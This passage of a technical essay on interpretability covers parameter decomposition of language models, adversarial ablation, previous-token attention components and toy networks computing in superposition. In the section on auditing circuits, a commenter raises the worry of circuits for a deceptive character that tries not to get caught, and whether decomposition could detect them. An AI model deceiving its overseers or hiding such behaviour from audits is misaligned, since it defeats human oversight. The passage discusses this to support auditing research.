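The same matrix can also be a sum of two components, one for each axis of the plane. If the first feature lies along an axis, it needs only one of these components, and each of the other features needs both. Averaging over the five features gives:

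| Split of the matrix | Components that respond | Components that are causally important |
|---|---|---|
| One per feature | 5 | 1 |
| One per axis | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Penalizing responses would therefore select the two axes, which give no information about what the network computes, while penalizing importance selects the five features. The results differ more as superposition increases, because each input overlaps with more components that it doesn't use.

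Sparse autoencoders and transcoders limit how many latents are active. They can do this because their latents belong to a separate, usually much wider network, which has its own thresholds and can learn to ignore small overlaps. Weight components have no thresholds, and they have to add up to the weights of the original network.

A dense feature adds to an autoencoder's penalty on every token where its latent is active, but it adds to a parameter decomposition's penalty only when the output depends on a component that reads the feature. The earlier detector that sums 500 dense features would therefore add almost nothing to the decomposition's penalty, because it rarely fires.

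### Why unused components must be removable in any combination

A weaker test would be to remove all the supposedly unused components together and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample that a worthless decomposition can pass this test perfectly.

For every input $x$ in the training data, we can invent a component $\theta_x$ whose weights produce the network's output on $x$, and give it an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. We then add one last component, equal to the network's weights minus the sum of all the others, and give it an importance of 0 everywhere. The components now add up to the network's weights, and each input uses exactly one of them, which reproduces the output exactly. No decomposition into the network's real mechanisms could score better. But the $\theta_x$ are just a lookup table of the network's outputs,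 so we could construct them all without examining its internals.

The table fails when unused components can be partly present. On any input, random masks leave about half of each unused entry in the weights, along with about half of the huge correction that makes the sum correct. These remnants are unrelated to the input and would ruin the output.

The same condition rules out milder forms of cheating. Suppose a real mechanism needs two rank-one components. A decomposition could replace them with a hundred components, each matching the activations on a particular kind of input, and mark only one as important at a time, which would reduce the number of components in use from two to one. But random masks would also partly switch on many of the other 99, and their combined output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

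A decomposition that meets the condition also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and a second set explains its output on another, a network with both sets should give approximately the right output on both. Researchers could then build an explanation of a whole behaviour from explanations of single inputs. The lookup table doesn't allow this, because adding the entry for one input spoils the output on another.

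### Noise that an adversary can exploit

Taken literally, however, the condition would also rule out the circuits that the theory of computation in superposition describes. In these constructions, the interference from idle circuits stays small because it has random signs and mostly cancels out. An adversary that chooses which idle circuits to remove can prevent the remaining interference from cancelling.

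Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each change some value in the network by 0.002, about half of them upwards and half downwards. If the signs are random, the total change is typically about 0.2. Removing a random amount of each circuit usually changes this total by only about 0.1. But an adversary can remove every circuit that pushes the value down and keep the rest, which leaves a total of about 10, ten times as large as a signal of size 1.

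Under the strict condition, many of these idle circuits would therefore count as causally important on every input, so a network built to use few circuits at a time would seem to use a large share of them. The mismatch grows with the size of the network, because the adversary's total grows in proportion to the number of circuits rather than to its square root.

Bushnaq and colleagues respond by limiting how precisely the adversary can adapt to an input. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch. Interference from an idle circuit may be positive on one text and negative on the next, so no single choice of $r_c$ can exploit it on all of them. A real flaw in the decomposition would affect many texts in the same way, so the adversary can still find it. In training, the adversary's choices carry over from batch to batch while the texts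 change, which has a similar effect.

They justify this by how people would use a decomposition. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the relevant components on every input. That choice would almost never match the signs of the interference on some unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that text. They also concede that the idle circuits are "*somewhat* involved" in computing the output. Leaving them out makes the description much shorter and only slightly less accurate.

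No one knows how resistant to an adversary a good decomposition should be. If it has too little resistance, explanations of separate inputs may not combine, but too strict a standard excludes valid decompositions.

### Sixty-four circuits that look like eight

Even when the importances are reliable, counting the important components can miss part of a network's structure. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a small version of the ping pong construction, in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers of width 21 and only one circuit runs at a time.

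The circuits come in groups of eight that start from the same place. Their components in the weight matrix have the same read direction $v$ and differ only in what they write, so they add up to a single rank-one component:

$$u_1v^\top + u_2v^\top + \dots + u_8v^\top = (u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_8)\,v^\top.$$

When one of the eight circuits runs, the merged component also writes to the destinations of the other seven. Those destinations are closed, so the extra writes have no effect. The merged component is therefore causally important exactly when one of its eight circuits runs.

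Whether the circuits are split into 64 components or merged into eight, each input needs one component. The importance penalty is therefore the same in both cases and doesn't push training to separate the circuits. But the inputs that use a merged component would be a mixture of eight unrelated tasks. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in language models, where some components took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along the read direction or against it.

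They therefore added a penalty on how often each component is important. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all $N$ positions in a batch. If importances are always 0 or 1, this is the number of positions that need component $c$. The two penalties are then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

The logarithm makes each use of a frequent component more expensive than a use of a rare one. Suppose all 64 circuits run equally often and a batch has 32,768 positions, as in the training of the language model's decomposition:

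| | 64 separate components | 8 merged components |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that need each component | 512 | 4,096 |
| Importance penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency penalty | 9 | 12 |

So the frequency penalty favours the 64 separate components. In the language model, it had half the weight of the importance penalty, so the combined penalties would be 5.5 and 7.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm partly by trial and error and partly from an argument about description length, and they aren't confident that it is the best choice. The penalty would also favor splitting a mechanism that many inputs really use into several pieces that are each used less often. Only the requirement that unused components be removable in any combination prevents this.

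### Results for a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the attention layers and multilayer perceptrons of their small language model. These matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters, and the rest are in the table that turns tokens into activations. The method could use up to 38,912 components. At the end of training, 9,972 of them were live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. Each position used an average of 205 live components, or 2.1% of them.

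The share was similar in most of the model, even though the layers had very different numbers of components:

| Layer | Live components | Used per position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so a singular value decomposition would produce up to 18,432 pieces, and most of them would probably respond at every position. 205 is small compared with that, but the number of live components is also well below 18,432. The total is therefore not evidence that the model stores more mechanisms than its matrices have dimensions, although this could still be true of individual matrices.

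A low count is useful only if the components account for what the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this by the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the correct next token. They also report the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Weights in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
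|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unused components scaled by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 6.7%. With only the used components, this falls to about 5.3%. The model still writes roughly the same kind of text, but it predicts no better than it did after 12% of its training.

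The unused components together account for the 0.22 difference in loss between 2.72 and 2.94. If they had no effect, the three middle rows would show the same loss. Many of them probably have effects too small to justify the penalty for keeping them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that importance is a matter of degree, and suggest that future methods could let researchers choose how much accuracy to trade for a shorter description.

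Adversarial ablation is a harder test. With 20 steps of optimisation, the adversary achieved a KL divergence of 0.83 between the original model and the ablated one. The divergence then rose quickly as the adversary got more steps:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of about 8. After 160 steps, the ablated model's divergence is much higher than that, because the model gives high probability to the wrong tokens. The adversary caused this without changing any component that the method rates as fully important.

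### Does a low count show that the model uses few mechanisms?

One objection to the figure of 205 is that the training penalises every component an input needs, so we would expect a small number whatever the model was like. Researchers also choose the strength of the penalty, which is one of the most sensitive settings according to Bushnaq and colleagues. If the penalty is too weak, too many components are important at once, and if it is too strong, the decomposition no longer reproduces the model. The figure of 205 therefore means little without the accompanying loss of 2.94, and a different penalty strength would have changed both.

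Tests on toy networks suggest that the method doesn't have to report sparse mechanisms where there are none. If it did, the objection would be decisive. Bushnaq and colleagues took the network with five features in two dimensions and inserted an identity matrix, which passes both dimensions on unchanged. Nearly every input needs the whole matrix. The stochastic method could have used up to 20 components for it, but it found two and marked both as important on almost every input. For the other matrix, it found the expected five components, one per feature. It also gave the right answer for a larger network with 40 features in ten dimensions.

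In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, the method split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 sparse components, and each input feature needed only its own. It split the next matrix, which reads the neurons' outputs, into 50 dense components that worked together.

However, too strong a penalty could still make the computation look sparser than it was. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too high, the second matrix also split into roughly one component per feature. The error was visible because the importances fell well below 1 and the network's outputs became inaccurate. They later traced most of this splitting to a technical fault that let masks go slightly below zero, and corrected it in the adversarial method. But the published tests with identity matrices used the stochastic method, which lacked the frequency penalty used on the language model. That penalty adds pressure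 to split components, so the tests don't fully validate the language model version.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition of the language model with half, twice and four times as many components available. The number that came into use at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the loss and the number used per position also stayed about the same. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just use however many components are available, as we would expect if the components were arbitrary fragments. The 2.1% figure does depend on the definition of a live component, since 205 out of 7,000 would be about 3%.

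The loss of 2.94 is also more informative than it would be if the method had been trained on it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues left out of the training any score computed with only the important components kept because, they report, including one makes it trivial to get an almost perfect result. This is plausible, since the auxiliary network can set thousands of switches at each position. It could pick components that happened to add up to the right output, even if they had nothing to do with how the model computes it.

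Experiments with transcoders show how a sparse description can look accurate for the wrong reasons. The transcoders were trained to replace all four multilayer perceptrons while preserving the model's final output. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations during training. When tested the same way, these transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18, less than the weight components did. But when each transcoder received activations that contained the errors of the earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. The weight components raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 whichever activations they received.

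The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another under one set of conditions. Weight components have less freedom to do this because they are parts of the original matrices and feed into the original nonlinearities. But the comparison somewhat favors the weight components, because the random masks had already exposed them to many kinds of partial replacement during training.

The adversarial results are the strongest reason for doubt. It seems more likely that the collapse at 160 steps occurs because some components matter on many inputs and the method wrongly marks them as unused than because of harmless interference, as in the example with 10,000 idle circuits. The adversary had to use the same choice for all 128 texts in the batch, which was meant to stop it from exploiting such interference. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a substantially more robust decomposition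 is possible. Random ablation supports the claim that the model can mostly do without the other 98% of its live components, but the claim is false if it means that one can remove any combination of them.

It is also unclear whether the method finds the same components each time. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best-matching read directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, and the write directions 0.48. For whole rank-one components the average was 0.28, which is far from complete agreement but well above the 0.01 measured before training. Whole components necessarily score lower than their directions, because the similarity between two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, scored 0.61 to 0.81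 on a comparable measure.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network might have many equally faithful decompositions. In that case, the number of components an input needs could be stable even without a single correct list of components. The experiments with different numbers of available components are consistent with this possibility but don't establish it.

Even if we counted the important components accurately and knew which ones belong together, the count would differ from the $z$ in the interference formula, because $z$ includes circuits that run without affecting the output. The decomposition gives those circuits an importance of zero. The 205 components also include some that the model needs at almost every position.

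## Mechanisms used on nearly every input

A network that uses few mechanisms per input may still use some of them on every input. In the earlier example of a layer with 10,000 neurons and 20,000 circuits, five of which run on each input, three of the five might always be the same and the other two a random pair from the rest. The average circuit would still run on 0.025% of inputs, as it would if all the circuits were equally rare, but each circuit other than those three would run on only 0.01%.

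The error formula gives a typical error of 0.32 either way, but the network could get a lower error by treating the three constant circuits differently from the rest.

### Room for circuits that always run

Circuits can share neurons because they seldom run at the same time. A circuit that always runs does so alongside every other circuit, so it disturbs all of them, and the neurons it uses are always exposed to noise. It would make sense to give such a circuit dedicated neurons. The following estimate extends the error formula to this case and is not a published result.

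Giving the three constant circuits their own neurons uses 30 of the 10,000. The other circuits share the remaining 9,970 neurons, and only two of those circuits are active at a time, so the typical error falls from 0.32 to 0.20. Alternatively, the network could keep the error at 0.32 and store about 50,000 circuits instead of 20,000.

The difference is larger when more circuits always run. Suppose that five occasional circuits are in use on each input, in addition to the constant ones, and that the layer holds 20,000 circuits in total:

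| Circuits that always run | Total in use | Error if all circuits share neurons | Error if constant circuits have their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 105 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 505 | 3.18 | 0.62 |

With 100 constant circuits, 105 circuits are in use on every input, and the layer still works about as well as it did with five. The strict limit therefore applies to the circuits that share neurons. The constant circuits have a looser limit, because each takes up ten neurons and 1,000 would fill the layer.

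A circuit doesn't have to run all the time to deserve its own neurons. Moving a circuit with frequency $p$ out of the shared space reduces the number in use there by $p$, but costs $d$ neurons. Since the mean-square error is proportional to $z$ and inversely proportional to the square of the width, the move pays off when

$$\frac{p}{z} > \frac{2d}{D}.$$

In the example with five circuits in use, this means any circuit that runs on more than about 1% of inputs. The estimate assumes that the separated circuits need to exchange little information with the others, since reading from the shared neurons would bring the noise back.

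### Attention to the previous token

The clearest example of constant use in a real model comes from attention in the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Attention moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Each attention layer of this model has six heads, which can attend to different positions. At every position, a query matrix and a key matrix turn the activations into a query vector and a key vector for each head. The dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key is a score, and a softmax turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

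Since the method splits both matrices into rank-one components, it also splits each score into contributions from pairs of components. If a query component reads $v_Q$ and writes $u_Q$, and a key component reads $v_K$ and writes $u_K$, the pair contributes

$$(v_Q \cdot x_t)\,(u_Q^\top R_\tau\, u_K)\,(v_K \cdot x_s)$$

to the score between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$. Here $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between them, and the middle factor uses only the parts of $u_Q$ and $u_K$ that belong to the head in question. If the first and last factors stay roughly constant, the contribution depends only on distance. Two components that are always in use can therefore make a head look one token back, whatever the text is about.

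In the second attention layer, the method found 15 live components in the query matrix and 48 in the key matrix. None of them was confined to a single head. The query component with the largest weights, q:316, was causally important on 96.7% of tokens, and the key component with the largest weights, k:329, on 99.8%. Their interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones in several heads, including the one that puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

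To test whether the pair causes this attention, Bushnaq and colleagues removed query components from the model and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise had a lot of it. Removing any other query component made no distinguishable difference. On individual prompts, they also subtracted only what q:316 and k:329 jointly contribute to the attention scores. This destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all heads where it had been moderate or strong.

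The second test is more specific, because removing q:316 altogether also removes its interactions with other key components. Both tests are good evidence that the pair produces most of the attention to recent tokens in this layer. They provide less evidence about the other 14 query components, because a component that matters on 2% of tokens would barely change an average over all tokens, even if it were essential on those tokens.

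The method also did not split these two components, which is reassuring because the penalties used in training favored splitting. A component that is important at every position adds 8.5 to the loss (before the overall coefficient), while eight pieces, with one important at each position, would add only 7 in total. The penalties therefore favored making the previous-token mechanism look like several rarer ones, but the requirement that unused components be removable seems to have prevented this.

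These two components make up about 0.02% of the model's live components but about 1% of those used at a typical position. They make up about a tenth of the 18.9 components used per position in their own layer.

### A constant component in a conditional mechanism

The query component q:316 also interacts with the key component k:119, which is causally important on 16% of tokens. These tokens are mainly punctuation marks, brackets and line breaks, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". The interaction is strongest at longer distances and draws attention back to earlier boundaries in the text. A model could use this to close a bracket or continue a list in the same format.

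A component that is nearly always in use can be part of a mechanism that depends on the input. Most of the attention scores in this layer seem to involve q:316 or k:329. An exception is the query component q:308, which responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It is usually causally important only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there", which brings a matching key component into use.

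A component's frequency can also understate how often its mechanism is used. Although k:119 is important on only 16% of tokens, later positions can continue to attend to those tokens. If they were scattered at random, about 97% of stretches of 20 tokens would contain at least one. The boundary mechanism could therefore affect most positions.

### Does a network have to use few components?

In *Alex Gibson's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Gibson objects to the assumption that a model uses a sparse set of components on each input. Another participant replied that the known methods for performing more computations in a layer than it has neurons rely on few of those computations receiving a non-baseline input.

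Gibson answered that this is meaningful only if "few" is given a number. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 multilayer perceptrons, or 36,864 in total. A theory of networks that perform more computations than they have neurons therefore starts from a far larger number than the model's 144 attention heads, which were what Gibson had in mind. He saw no reason to rule out an explanation in which every head contributes to every output.

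Gibson's example was ACDC, an automated method that looks for a small part of a model that can perform a given task. He thought that when such a method fails to find a small part, this shows that the approach doesn't explain the network's behaviour, even when it does find one. People tend to see only a failure of the method. He added that sparse autoencoders wouldn't help if several heads had independent behaviours, because they would need exponentially many features. For example, ten heads that each do one of two things have 1,024 possible combinations, and a description that allowed only one active feature at a time would need a feature for each combination.

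The theory of interference is consistent with Gibson's view of heads. Each head has its own weights, so all 144 can work on every input, just as circuits with their own neurons can. The previous-token result partly supports his view, since q:316 and k:329 act in several heads on almost every token. But the layer that contains them uses only about 2% of its live components at each position. A model can use every head to produce an output while using few of the mechanisms spread across those heads.

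The interference argument also can't show that a particular model computes in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Otherwise, they argue, the network wouldn't be modular and nobody could decompose it into separate functional parts. This gives a reason to hope for sparsity but doesn't show that a given model has it.

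Arora and colleagues provide some evidence against Gibson's broader claim. They found that about 100 neurons from the multilayer perceptrons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. However, controlling a behaviour may take fewer parts than producing it. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of "is" and "are" equally on every input. It helps the model produce a verb, but a search for neurons that affect the choice between the two forms would miss it. Mechanisms that are always in use are especially easy to miss because they contribute equally to both sides of a comparison.

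Gibson's worry about faithfulness is harder to dismiss. The discussion of *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* cites a finding that similar methods, which search for a useful part of a network by switching off the rest, can do well on vision tasks even if the network's weights are random. One commenter compared this to finding a usable screw among enough randomly shaped scraps of metal, and argued that such a find wouldn't make it pointless to study a real screw. But the finding shows that a small working part isn't enough evidence of how the whole network works. Parameter decomposition has a stricter test, since the unused components must be removable in many combinations, but the decomposition of the language model only partly passed it.

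### The circuits most worth auditing

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced their 2026 method, a commenter raised a more practical concern. The method seemed to rely on each component affecting only a small share of tokens, but the most important circuits to understand are probably useful on many. The commenter was thinking of circuits for a deceptive character that tries not to get caught, or for reasoning about how to steer events towards a particular outcome. These might be used on roughly one token in 10,000 during pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. If they drove dangerous deception in a model after further training, they would be used much more often.

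A circuit that is used at only one in 10,000 positions is not in itself a problem for the method. The decomposition of the small language model trained on about 13 billion positions, so such a circuit would have been used about 1.3 million times. A circuit used at one in ten million positions would have been used about 1,300 times, and its components would have fallen below the threshold for counting as live. The difficulty the commenter describes arises with mechanisms used on nearly every input.

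One of the method's authors replied that it can find components that are important on many tokens, such as the previous-token pair. The author conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every position of every prompt, but expected circuits that aren't in use almost all the time to be much more manageable. The author didn't know whether the current method could separate two very frequent circuits under realistic conditions. In theory, the author expected it to separate them unless they were always in use at the same times, because separating them would lower the training loss.

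This answers the claim that the method can only find rare mechanisms. It is less reassuring for auditing, since the previous-token pair was an easy case in some ways. Its two components had the largest weights in their matrices, and researchers already knew that language models attend to the previous token. If an unfamiliar component were used on 99.8% of tokens, an auditor would learn almost nothing about its purpose from a list of those tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues identified the purpose of this pair from its weights and ablations. An auditor who suspects a model of deception would have to do the same without knowing in advance what to look for.

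### Two components that are always used together

A small example shows why frequent circuits are harder to separate and why circuits with identical patterns of use are impossible to separate by counting. Suppose circuit A reads the direction $v_1$ and writes $u_1$, while circuit B reads $v_2$ and writes $u_2$. The two read directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The combined weights are

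$$W = u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top,$$

but we can also write the same matrix as

$$W = \tfrac12(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2)^\top + \tfrac12(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2)^\top.$$

The first split has one component per circuit, and the second mixes the circuits. When only A is in use, the activations point along $v_1$. The first split then needs one component, but the second needs two, because both of its components read part of $v_1$. When A and B are both in use, both splits generally need two components.

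Suppose each circuit is in use on a share $p$ of inputs, independently of the other. The average number of components needed is then $2p$ for the first split and $2(1-(1-p)^2)$ for the second:

| Frequency of each circuit | One component per circuit | Mixed components | Saving from separating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
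| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0% |

This agrees with the author's reply. Separating the circuits lowers the penalty as long as neither runs on every input, but at 99% the gain is so small that training could easily fail to separate them.

Circuits that are always used together cause the same problem even if they are rare. If A and B run on the same 1% of inputs, both splits need two components on those inputs and none on the others, so both average 0.02 components per input. The penalty on frequent components can't distinguish the splits either, because all four components are used equally often. Only an input that used one circuit without the other would favour the correct split.

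The tie breaks in favor of the mixed split if the two circuits always receive equal signals, because the activations then have no part along $v_1 - v_2$ and the mixed split needs only its first component. In that case, it seems reasonable to say that the network has a single mechanism. If the signals vary separately, A and B could be doing unrelated things, and someone who wanted to remove one and keep the other would need to tell them apart.

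If components could have any rank, counting them would favour merging A and B, because one component is fewer than two. In episode 41 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition, describes the extreme case, in which the whole network is a single component. That component would have the right weights and give a count of one on every input, but it would explain nothing. Limiting each component to rank one prevents the merger here, because $W$ has rank two, but it doesn't determine which pair of rank-one components is correct.

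The same ambiguity returns when researchers try to group components into larger mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by looking for the grouping with the shortest description. If there are $k$ groups, each use of a group costs

$$\log_2 k + \alpha r,$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to say which group it is, $r$ is the number of rank-one components in the group, and $\alpha$ sets how much those components cost. Two components that are in use at every position cost $2\log_2 k + 2\alpha$ per position if they are separate. Merging them reduces this to $\log_2(k-1) + 2\alpha$. With 9,972 groups, that saves about 13 bits at every position, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The procedure would therefore favour merging any two components that are always in use, even if they were in different layers and had nothing to do with each other.

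Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this grouping, because they could usually interpret single components without it. They also point out that it only compares components at the same position in a text. It could therefore miss a mechanism whose query and key components work at different positions.

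## Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

The limit on how many circuits a network can use per input matters only if the network packs its circuits into shared neurons. The calculations behind this limit come from hand-designed networks, so they don't show whether such packing works in practice or whether training ever produces it.

### Rotations built by hand

*Rotations in Superposition*, published in December 2025, tests the design by Linsefors and Bushnaq on a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. The network holds 557 circuits of width 4, but only 250 would fit if each circuit had its own neurons. Every circuit neuron has six copies.

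Each circuit has an on/off variable $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the circuit should rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle in each of five layers, and if $\alpha$ is 0, it should do nothing. Two of its four neurons pass $\alpha$ on to the next layer using

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1.5),$$

which is 0 for $\alpha$ below 0.25 and 1 for $\alpha$ above 0.75, so small errors disappear at both ends.

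The other two neurons hold the vector. Each receives one coordinate of the rotated vector plus $2\alpha - 1$. When the circuit is on, the input is the coordinate plus 1, which is never negative for a vector of length 1, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the next layer subtracts the 1. When the circuit is off, the neuron receives $-1$ plus a little noise, and the ReLU outputs zero. Like the angle in the earlier example, the vector is dense whenever its circuit is on.

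The researchers ran the network on all 557 inputs with one circuit in use, 55,700 random pairs, and 55,700 random triples. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the zero vector. The last column below comes from putting their numbers into their adapted error formula.

| Circuits in use | Average circuit beats guessing for | Every circuit beats guessing for | Predicted mean-square error after five rotations |
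|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 rotations | 2 rotations | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 rotations | 1 rotation | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3 rotations | none | 0.91 |

The predictions are accurate while errors are small, but too low in later layers. With one circuit in use, the formula gives a mean-square error of 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but by then the real network does no better than guessing.

The predicted error rises about fifteenfold when two circuits are active instead of one, whereas the basic formula would double it. That formula assumes that different circuits have unrelated weights, but all of these circuits handle $\alpha$ in the same way. The signals from this shared part have eight times the mean square of those from the rotation. The design can cancel the shared signal that a circuit receives from itself, but not the one it receives from another active circuit.

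A rough count also helps explain why a second working circuit does so much harm. An idle circuit that shares neurons with one working circuit gets a false $\alpha$ of 1/6, below the threshold of 0.25. One that shares neurons with two working circuits gets 1/3 and starts to switch on. With two circuits in use, this happens to about ten idle circuits. The researchers think the runaway errors described earlier start in the on/off variables of idle circuits.

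This network's $T(d/D)^2$ is 0.0089, well above the limit of about 0.004 that one of the builders gave. With 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, staying below 0.004 would mean storing fewer than 250 circuits, the number that fit without sharing neurons. The builder acknowledged that networks small enough for a laptop leave little room for superposition in this range. At the limit, a network could hold $0.004 \times D/d$ times as many circuits as it could with separate neurons for each, so the possible gain grows with the network's width. For circuits of width 4, a layer with GPT-2 Small's 3,072 neurons could hold about three times as many, and a layer would need about 10,000 neurons to hold ten times as many.

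The test also assumes that the set of working circuits is fixed from the start. The input sets each $\alpha$, and the layers only copy it. The same builder called this a convenience, and expected that in a real network the results of earlier layers would determine which circuits run later. Such a network would have to select circuits using noisy values. But a commenter argued that GPT-2 Small already has a summary of a text's topic and style after its first attention layer, which could rule out many circuits early.

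### Training on AND gates

The rotation network shows that suitable weights exist, but nobody trained it. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a one-layer network to compute the AND of every pair of features. His standard set-up has 1,000 neurons and 100 features, with exactly three features on in each input, so three of the 4,950 AND gates should output 1. A trainable read-out maps the neurons to the outputs. Most gates have neither feature on, so he weighted the loss to give equal importance to three groups of gates, those with neither, one or both features on.

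In the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a small random subset of the features. Newgas's network instead learned to have every neuron read every feature, using one of two weights. These were typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest.

For any given pair of features, the neurons then fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other features, they output the following:

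| Weights on the two features | Neither on | First on | Second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the first and last rows, subtract the two in the middle and multiply the result by four, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The read-out does this with the average of each group, so all 1,000 neurons contribute to every gate. The third active feature disturbs each neuron, but much of this averages out. Even with enough neurons for each gate to have its own, the network spread every gate over all of them.

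This counts against Linsefors's prediction that each circuit connects to only a few neurons, but not against a limit on the number of gates in use. With ten features and therefore 45 gates on, training started to favour solutions that didn't compute an AND properly, especially when there were no more neurons than features. Some of these networks just output about 0.4 times the sum of the two features.

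The network's size and the way it was trained also limit what we can conclude from its dense wiring. In the sparse construction, each neuron takes input from a fraction $\log^2 m/\sqrt{D}$ of the $m$ features. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this fraction is 67%, so even the "sparse" construction isn't sparse at this size. The training also used weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights and so favours spreading a computation over many small weights. Ten weights of 0.1 have the same sum as one weight of 1, but only a tenth of the penalty.

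Newgas's post on the same work, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, reports that freezing the first layer at random weights and training only the read-out gave a similar loss, worse by a constant factor. A commenter on the post pointed out that the theory paper already had a dense construction with random weights. So the network may have learned a slightly better version of what random weights provide without training. Newgas also didn't test noisy inputs or inputs in superposition, which a later layer in a deep network would have to handle.

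### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

An earlier toy network, by Braun and colleagues, seemed to be a simpler example of a network learning to compute in superposition. It approximates 100 functions with 50 neurons, and researchers also used it to test parameter decomposition. Each function is $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. A connection that bypasses the neurons supplies the $x$, so the neurons only need to supply the ReLU.

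Ignoring one of the ReLUs gives a mean-square error of 1/6 when its feature is active. If the network computed 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and ignored the rest, the average error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 much the same, so it appeared to be sharing neurons.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat and colleagues trace this advantage to an accident of the set-up. The network places the 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and reads them back along the same directions. Two such directions overlap by about 0.03, so the bypass mixes a little of every feature into every output. The neurons have to correct for this, which makes their real target

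$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $M$ describes the correction.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the trained network no longer achieved a loss below 0.083 on sparse inputs. As they increased $M$ from zero, the loss fell almost linearly, then rose again for large $M$. To check whether $M$ only helped training find a good solution, they trained a network with it and then continued training without it. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above. They haven't fully worked out how the network uses $M$, but the neurons read and write mostly within a 50-dimensional subspace that $M$ determines.

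So this network isn't evidence that training finds computation in superposition. The result also weakens the earlier tests of parameter decomposition. The methods may have described the network's weights correctly, but researchers can't use this network to check whether the methods recover mechanisms that share neurons.

*Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) revives the example by removing the bypass and, at Bushnaq's suggestion, changing the loss. The researchers trained 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs, with two features active on average, and minimised the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. This matters when a network can either get some functions right and ignore others, or get all of them slightly wrong:

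| Errors on two functions | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

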